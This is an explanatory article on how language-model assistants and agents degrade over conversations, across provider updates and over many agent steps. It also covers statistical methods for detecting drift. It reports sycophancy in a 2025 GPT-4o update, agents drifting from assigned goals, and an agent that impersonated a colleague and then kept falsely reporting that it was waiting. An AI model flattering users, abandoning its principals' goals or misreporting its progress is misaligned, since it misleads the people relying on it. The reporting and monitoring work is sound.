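With ten runs at each point, the margin of error is ±34 percentage points, so the 20-point increase could be due to chance. With 50 runs, the margin is ±15 points, so the increase is clear. The office should also use several different conversations, because copies of one conversation show only that conversation's effect.

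*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) compares a single reply with two kinds of six-turn conversation. In one, the user only types "Continue", and in the other, the user asks for changes, such as "Make it more novel". If a model breaks its instructions only when the user asks for changes, the requests are the cause, not the number of turns.

### Long inputs and competing statements

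A language model draws on earlier text through attention, a calculation that gives each earlier token a score and then a share of influence. If s* is the score of the text that contains the answer and s_j is the score of each other token, the answer's share is:

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

Suppose the woman's statement that her household has three members contributes 100,000 to the sum, and each irrelevant token contributes 1. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, the statement still gets 91% of the attention. If she also mentions her sister's household of two, and that remark adds another 100,000, the statement's share falls to 48%.

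In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested this prediction on five small open models, which had to find a sentence giving "the secret code of the river". With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, one model found the code at least 96% of the time. When statements of the same form as that sentence replaced the neutral text, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across the five models, attention on the right sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while input length explained only 2 to 8%.

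Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the text marked either code as correct, so the model could only guess. The experiment therefore overstates how badly models retrieve information. Statements that gave codes for other things did little harm in the shorter inputs, where Liu could measure their effect separately.

Larger models now cope well with length alone. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of a set of puzzles with about 99,000 tokens of input and 42.0% with 790,000. With ten runs at each length, the difference could be chance. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on an OpenAI retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens.

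Older models vary more in how they handle long inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek V3.1 lost 5 percentage points on the longer inputs, while three Llama models lost more than 26.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

A conversation can cause errors long before its length becomes a problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took about 100 instructions for each of six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and split each instruction into pieces. They gave models the same information in three ways: as the original instruction, as all the pieces in one message, or as one piece at a time from a simulated user. They ran each case ten times with 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

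Models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording did little harm. Scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces came one at a time. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 93% on database queries with the original instruction, 86.5% with the pieces in one message and 46% over several turns. The scoring favoured the longer conversations, because it counted the best of a model's attempts.

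Laban and colleagues also measured how much scores varied between runs. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Over several turns, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. They conclude that the models mainly became less reliable rather than less able.

The choice of measures favours that conclusion. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, and on those an instruction has an aptitude of 100 even if only two of ten runs succeed. A drop from ten successes to five therefore leaves aptitude at 100 and raises unreliability from 0 to 100. The fall in the average score does not depend on these measures.

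The models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on those answers. Reasoning models did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. With the temperature set to zero, unreliability was still about 30 points.

The test is artificial because the user is simulated. The researchers also didn't warn the models that more information would follow, but adding a warning raised scores by only about one point. With two of the models, the loss appeared even when the researchers split an instruction into just two pieces.

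Newer models still show the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models at temperature zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, the loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss.

They then tested whether a model's own earlier replies were the cause. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and generated the final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss, so a model's earlier mistakes can worsen its later answers. The gain was 22 points on tasks that required function calls, but scores on coding tasks fell by 13 points, perhaps because deleting the replies also removed useful drafts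 of the code.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. Some of those conversations had failed by bad luck and would improve on any second attempt, so for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they also regenerated the later replies without editing anything. Scores were still 8.5 points higher on average with an edited reply than in this control.

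*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. It attributes the loss to a gap between what the user expresses and what the model understands, not to a lack of ability. Using a second model to turn the scattered messages into an explicit instruction reduces the loss. This fits the finding that models do well when they receive all the pieces at once.

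Training can also reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to answer a request that arrives in pieces as they would answer the complete request. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message scores. Chen and colleagues note that even leading models still show the loss.

A model that sensibly declines to guess can also give in later in the conversation. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns. Some of the 17 models first declined to answer, then accepted wrong suggestions about as readily as right ones.

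### Instructions a model can repeat but does not follow

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven models kept to a rule from the start of a conversation. One rule required exactly three bullet points in every answer, and later questions invited longer replies. When a model failed, the researchers asked it to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation, and it could do so in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%). Retrieving the instruction again may therefore not be enough to make a model follow it.

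Most of these failures are not evidence of drift, because the average success rate barely changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%). The test did not measure success at turn 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but its success rate was already only 64% at turn 3 and fell to 54% by turn 12.

A follow-up tested the other six models in longer conversations. They followed the rule in 94.4% of responses at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 responses at each point, the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 is three responses. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 involved counting something in the response, which a model can also get wrong in its first reply.

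### Persona and goals

Changes in persona are harder to judge because there is often no correct answer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session at 12 points and asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, one model replied that it had no preference, but after the real session it chose Python.

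A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the coding session. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift appeared early and did not grow. But its size depended on the judge. Across those sessions, the main judge's scores shifted by an average of 0.165 points, while the combined scores of two judges showed almost no shift.

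How much a model drifts may also depend on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B and found that it drifted only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further from its usual pattern in conversations about philosophy or emotional problems.

A shift in goals has more serious consequences when a system can act. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging them to favour low emissions instead. The drift score is:

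Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal and 20% against it has a drift of 0.2. *Technical Report* (2025) found goal drift in every agent it tested. Menon and colleagues later found almost no drift over 30 steps in newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

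The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The experiment used one GPT-4o-mini run and ten random seeds, so the exact scores mean little. It does show that a model can resist direct pressure and still copy earlier mistakes in its input. A welfare office that switches models during a case could pass on errors in the same way.

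### Reminders, summaries and fresh starts

Reminders reduce drift but rarely eliminate it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 conversations in which models played a student with ADHD to compare general reminders with specific corrections. A second model wrote the corrections after comparing the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start.

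| Study | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Repeat all earlier pieces at every turn | Scores improve by 15–20% but stay below those for a single message |
| Zhu and Yuan | Restate the rule after a failure | Full recovery in 53–100% of cases, depending on the model |
| Leins and colleagues | Two-sentence reminder | Drift rate falls by 22–27% |
| | Restate the full persona | Drift rate falls by 35–38% |
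| | Correct specific behaviour | Drift rate falls by 87% |

Reminders at fixed times worked about as well as reminders triggered by a detected change. A reminder's content may matter less than it seems. Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant style in nearly all their models with a short exchange of about 78 tokens. But in a test of format rules, an exchange with the same structure and unrelated content worked just as well.

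Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation if the current one goes wrong, and to put all their requirements in the first message. The woman would then state her household size, income and question together. Their results support this advice, since models lost only about 5% of their score when all the pieces came in one message.

A summary is riskier because it may leave something out. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave mostly older models the same series of operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. Ding and colleagues found that automatic summaries did not reliably undo persona drift. Across 169 summaries, the average change was only 0.03 points.

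Reminders can also preserve outdated facts. If the woman's older child moves out during the conversation, a reminder that still lists a household of three will lead the assistant to apply the wrong limit. When Zhu and Yuan changed a rule partway through but left the old one in the reminder, models followed the old rule in 74% of cases. That fell to 0% once the researchers updated the reminder.

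## Change between one date and another

Reminders and fresh starts cannot help if the assistant itself has changed since the woman last used it. If repeated runs confirm that its answer went from no in June to yes in July, the change has several possible causes.

The supplier may have replaced the model. The office's software requests the model by name through an application programming interface (API). Some names always refer to the same version, while others refer to whichever version the supplier has chosen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that can point to updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

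Someone may also have edited the system prompt, the instructions that software places before every conversation. Or the model and its instructions may be unchanged, but a fault in the servers that run the model spoils some replies.

Two other causes don't involve any change to the system. If more self-employed people start using the assistant, its error rate may rise because their monthly income is harder to work out. And if the government has raised the limit, an answer that used to be correct may now be wrong.

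### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. These models are long out of date, but the dispute over the results is still useful. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
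| Write code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Give an opinion when a survey asks for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answer US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change could be due to chance. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers differed between runs.

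Average scores did not show all of the change. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some errors and made new ones.

The prime-number test was the most disputed. Its prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version of the model wrote out its working, averaging 638 characters, while the June version wrote about four characters and called nearly every number composite (not prime). The first version of the study used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

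In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

The scores in the table come from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version did much better than guessing in that study. The two findings are compatible because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which are the easy ones. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are multiples of 2 or 5. A model that recognised only those multiples and called every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The March version's score matches that figure,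 which may be a coincidence, but the score is not good evidence that the model could test whether a number is prime.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost a capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas developers regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper post-training. The results for code support their objection. The June version wrote better programs, but the formatting marks it added around them stopped the programs from running. Neither study shows how the June version would have scored on the prime numbers if it had written out its working.

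They accept that a change in behaviour can harm users just as much. If a company's software had run GPT-4's code directly, most of that code would have failed in June, even though the model had become better at programming. The opposite happened in the Wikipedia task, where the March version scored 1.2% partly because its replies did not fit the format the surrounding software expected. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra on the result for developers: "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving."

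The pattern of change over time can suggest a cause. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT through 2023 and found that its scores moved in steps. On one reading test, its score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. A step suggests a new release, because gradual changes in the users or the world would more likely produce a slope.

### Updates and faults that providers have explained

In 2023 many users were sure that GPT-4 had got worse. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but complained that OpenAI published no release notes that could settle the matter. Since then, providers have traced several waves of complaints to specific changes.

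On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery. A benefits assistant built on such a model might give in to an applicant who insisted that she qualified.

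Faults in the systems that run a model can have similar effects without any new training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that overlapped that August and early September. The first sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

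Another fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Because of the third fault, the software that selects the most probable tokens before sampling sometimes dropped the most probable one. If the dropped token was the correct income limit, the model could only choose a wrong one. This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

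Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, led to another investigation in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model:

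| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one test |

The short-reply instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% fall only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a general decline. Developers who used the same models directly through the API saw no decline.

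These accounts do not show how common such faults are, because providers can explain only the faults they find and choose to publish. Customers may also have to act before they know the cause. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into three parts of the company's API, but the opening notice gave no cause.

### Ten weeks of the same questions

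Outsiders can look for change by asking the same questions repeatedly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put a fixed set of questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers 22 questions for which staff annotated the repeated answers by hand. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff assessed the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

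Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

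A change from a wrong answer on Sunday to a right one on Monday may reflect only variation between runs. Drift would be a lasting change in how often each answer appears. Full Fact's method is better suited to examining answers closely than to detecting small changes, because its 22 questions cover only a small part of what people ask.

The outdated figures are a different matter, because the answers stayed the same after the facts had changed. Tech.co's *Study*, a news article about tests by the BBC, gives two similar examples. ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office. To keep a fixed set of questions valid, testers have to update the correct answers whenever the facts change.

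Changing the questions makes a trend harder to interpret. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. But NewsGuard tests claims that are circulating at the time of each audit. Its June questions, for example, came from that month's news, including the war between Israel and Iran (NewsGuard, 2025). The chatbots may have got worse, or the later claims may have been harder to check. New questions are still needed to measure how chatbots handle current events.

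### Comparing two dates

Suppose the welfare office keeps a panel of 500 questions with known answers. Its assistant got 450 right in June (90%) and 430 right in July (86%). One way to compare the two rates is to divide the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With both months combined, the rate is 88%, so:

z = (0.90 − 0.86) / √(0.88 × 0.12 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.95

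By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, so this one falls just short of that. But the formula treats the two months as if they used different questions. It allows for the chance that July's questions were harder, which is impossible with a fixed panel.

A better test looks only at the questions whose result changed. Suppose 35 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the assistant has not changed, each of these 50 was equally likely to go either way, as with a coin toss, because a question that the assistant gets right 70% of the time has the same chance of right then wrong as of wrong then right (0.7 × 0.3 in both cases). The test, named after the statistician Quinn McNemar, gives:

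z = (35 − 15) / √(35 + 15) ≈ 2.83

Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The same fall of four points is now clear evidence of change, and the office also has a list of 35 newly wrong answers to examine. If most of them concern households with a second job, the office can start by investigating those cases.

The panel has a detection limit. If about 50 results change between dates, a true fall of four points will be statistically significant at the 5% level about four times in five, but a fall of one point usually will not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier drift studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, for not stating the resolution of their measurements. Without that figure, a report of no change could mean that the system was stable or that the test was too small to detect a change.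 Anthropic's routing fault would at first have affected only about four of the 500 questions (0.8%), and about 80 at its peak.

### Testing every day

An office that tests once a month could miss a fault that lasts a week. But if it runs a test at the 5% level every day, each day brings a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Staff who investigate a false alarm nearly every month will soon stop investigating. A stricter daily threshold reduces false alarms but misses small, lasting changes, because it uses only one day's results. A cumulative control chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, adds up the evidence across days.

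Suppose the assistant normally makes 50 errors a day on the panel, with a standard deviation of 5. The office wants to detect a rise of five errors a day, or one percentage point. Each day it updates a running total S, where x is that day's number of errors:

New S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − 52.5)

The 52.5 is the normal number of errors plus half the rise the office wants to detect. On ordinary days the total falls back towards zero. If the assistant makes 56, 54 and 57 errors on three successive days, the total rises to 3.5, 5 and 9.5. The office investigates when the total passes 25.

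With these settings, a lasting rise of five errors a day sets off the alarm after about ten days on average, and false alarms occur about once every two and a half years. A rule that sets off the alarm only when a single day has more than 65 errors gives a similar rate of false alarms, but takes about 44 days on average to detect the same rise. These averages are calculated for daily counts that are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, so the office should check the settings against its own records.

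The chart is slower than a daily rule at detecting a sudden collapse that lasts a few hours, and many offices would use both. Neither can detect a change in reasoning that leaves the decisions the same. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) warn banks that an agent may start to reach its usual decisions on a different basis that someone could exploit. They propose comparing the agent's written reasoning over time as well, although that reasoning may not reflect what determined the decision.

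### Changes in what people ask

A fixed panel cannot detect a change in the users. For that, companies often use the population stability index (PSI), which banks developed to monitor credit scoring. It sorts the inputs into categories and compares each category's share now, a, with its earlier share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The index is zero if all the shares are the same. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. In this example, the assistant's accuracy within each category stays the same.

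| Question | Share in June | Share in July | Accuracy | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 60% | 45% | 95% | 0.043 |
| Appeals | 30% | 30% | 90% | 0 |
| Self-employment | 10% | 25% | 70% | 0.137 |

The index is about 0.18, a moderate change. Overall accuracy falls from 91% to about 87%, although the assistant is no worse at any kind of question. Restoring an older model would not help, but better instructions on self-employment might.

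The usual thresholds do not depend on sample size. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M), where B is the number of categories and N and M are the numbers of questions in the two periods. With ten categories and 100 questions in each period, that is 0.18, the same as in the example. With 10,000 questions in each period, it is about 0.002.

The index also depends on the categories. If the office sorted questions only by language, it would miss the increase in self-employed applicants. Pandey notes in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) that standard drift tools assume structured inputs and simple numerical outputs, so they are poorly suited to language. A model can sort free text into categories first, but a change in that model could look like a change in the users.

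### Whether the API still serves the same model

Even if accuracy looks normal, an office may want to know whether its supplier has changed the model. It can save a large sample of replies when it approves the model, collect new replies to the same prompts later, and test whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) does this by comparing similarity within and between the two sets. If A is the average similarity between pairs of old replies, B between pairs of new replies, and C between an old reply and a new one, the difference is:

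D = A + B − 2C

Suppose each reply is only a figure for the income limit, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The old model gave $3,000 in 70% of replies, $3,500 in 20% and $2,500 in 10%. The new model gave the same figures in 50%, 40% and 10% of replies. Two old replies match 54% of the time, two new ones 42%, and an old and a new one 44%, so D is 0.54 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.08. If the model had not changed, D would be zero, apart from chance variation.

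To find out how large D can be by chance, the tester mixes the old and new replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets and recalculates D. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the model has probably changed. For longer text, the researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character.

With about ten samples per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. They also applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. A difference does not prove that a service is worse or dishonest, because the service may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory or use different software.

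The threshold has to match the way the office will use the test. Small samples vary more than large ones, so a threshold based on large samples will raise too many alarms with small ones. In a simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, a threshold set by a common method flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents even though they had not changed. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers set the threshold with a procedure that matched the test in use.

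### Tracing a change to its cause

Once the office has confirmed that something changed, it can vary one part of the system at a time. Each comparison needs enough runs to rule out chance.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run the panel on the general model name and on the earlier dated version on the same day |
| New instructions | Run the panel with the old and new system prompts on the same model |
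| Serving fault | Run the panel on the same model version through another provider |
| Different users | Run June's real questions again and compare the results with those from June |
| Changed world | Check the panel's answers against the current rules |

Comparing providers is useful because serving faults are often limited to one of them. Two of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 did not affect Amazon's or Google's platforms, and the third, a routing fault, affected far fewer requests there.

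Causes can also combine. An instruction to keep replies short might be harmless with one model but damaging with its successor, so the office should test the new prompt with both models. It also needs to save the complete input for each case, including the documents that the software retrieved. Pandey describes a system in which a customer-profile service began to time out and the software used old or default values instead. Incorrect approvals rose for some requests, but the error logs showed nothing wrong, and testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem.

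### What pinning a version can prevent

Many providers let customers pin a model by requesting a dated version instead of a general name, which prevents the provider from substituting a newer model. Pinning would have protected a developer from the change between the March and June versions of GPT-4, but perhaps only for a while, since Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months.

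Pinning a model version did not protect customers from Anthropic's faults in 2025, because a request for the right version could still go to the wrong server. Pinning the model also does not stop the software around it from changing. In 2026, Claude Code behaved differently for users who stayed on the same model, because Anthropic had changed the default settings and the system prompt. A customer who writes the system prompt and chooses the settings can keep both fixed, but someone who uses a finished product usually cannot. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend recording the model version and a digital fingerprint of the system prompt for each agent, so that any change to either triggers a new check.

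An office that runs an open model on its own computers has the most control, because it can keep the same weights for as long as it likes. But it then has to find serving faults itself, and its users will still change.

A pinned model's knowledge also goes out of date, so the office should pin only the model and keep the rules in a document it can update. When the provider retires the pinned version, the office can run both the old and new versions on its panel and examine every answer that changes before it switches.

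## The four failures in agents that take many steps

Suppose the welfare office replaces its assistant with an agent that reads income records, decides claims, sends letters and keeps notes on each case. The agent can fail in the same four ways, but each step uses the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can make every later step wrong.

### How each failure changes

In an agent, a false belief leads to a wrong action. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work by typing commands. In 30.7% of them, the decisive mistake was an assumption the agent had not checked. In one run, GPT-5 ran a command to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared 21 steps later.

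The benefits agent could make a similar mistake by opening the file of another woman with the same name. It would then compare that woman's income with the correct limit and send a letter that agreed with everything in the file. Pandey describes a commercial system that matched a client to a near-duplicate record. Every later step passed its own checks, and the operators took several days to notice the error.

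When an agent makes a bad inference, it makes a bad plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Agents' failures start more often with a bad plan than with a bad command. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the largest group of mistakes overall, but about two-thirds of them resulted from an earlier mistake. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning.

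An inconsistent agent may take a different sequence of actions each time it runs the same task. In one run it might look up the current rule before deciding the woman's claim, while in another it might skip that step and rely on memory.

Drift can enter stored memory. If the agent wrongly notes that the woman's household has two members, it may read that note again next month, so starting a new conversation no longer removes the error. The note works like the inherited record that led newer models into goal drift. Wang and colleagues found that agents kept and reused wrong information in 74 of 95 failed runs. When an agent noticed it was stuck, it typically changed its next action but kept the belief that caused the problem.

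### Multiplying the errors

The usual argument against long tasks is a multiplication. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, then for n steps:

Chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If a check catches and repairs four-fifths of the errors, only 0.2% of steps still contain an error, and the task's success rate rises to 82%.

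A repair rate of four-fifths is optimistic for a small model. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) used a model judge to examine runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use, and found that Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps. The middle row of the table applies that rate to an agent that is right 99% of the time.

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
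| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 18.7% | 92% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% | 14% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to make a more hopeful point. The number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is:

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps when accuracy per step is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

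### Why real errors are not independent

In Rahman and colleagues' software engineering runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In tasks done through a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Because errors cluster, flawless runs are more common than simple multiplication predicts, but an agent that has gone wrong is likely to keep going wrong. The software engineering rates imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 25% of runs of the average length, 28 steps, would contain no error. With clustering, the figure is about 42%, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs.

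Some of this clustering may come from the tasks, because a hard task produces many errors in a row even if no error causes the next. To isolate the effect of a model's own mistakes, Sinha and colleagues used a task in which every step is equally easy. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge or plan of their own. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns.

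The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one. This is probably because models learn during pretraining to continue text the way it began, including its mistakes.

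Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models tested. With a chain of thought, their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order and in groups, so this task is easier than one in which each step needs the previous result.

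A newer experiment in that stricter form, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), had a model compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A single uncorrected slip would almost certainly give the wrong checksum, and at 99% accuracy per step the whole chain would succeed only 14% of the time. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by sampling repeated answers and comparing them. Like the million-step Tower of Hanoi solution, this result used checks at every step, so it doesn't show how a model performs without them.

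In tests with realistic tasks, success rates still fall steeply as the tasks get longer. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office work on a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. When *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened tasks in a simulated physical setting without changing their type, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 7%.

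However, the decline doesn't follow the simple formula. Across ten models and 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports average success rates of 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. For most models, the first drop was larger than independent errors would produce. The average rate then levelled off, whereas independent errors would have kept lowering it, so the groups of tasks probably differed in more than length.

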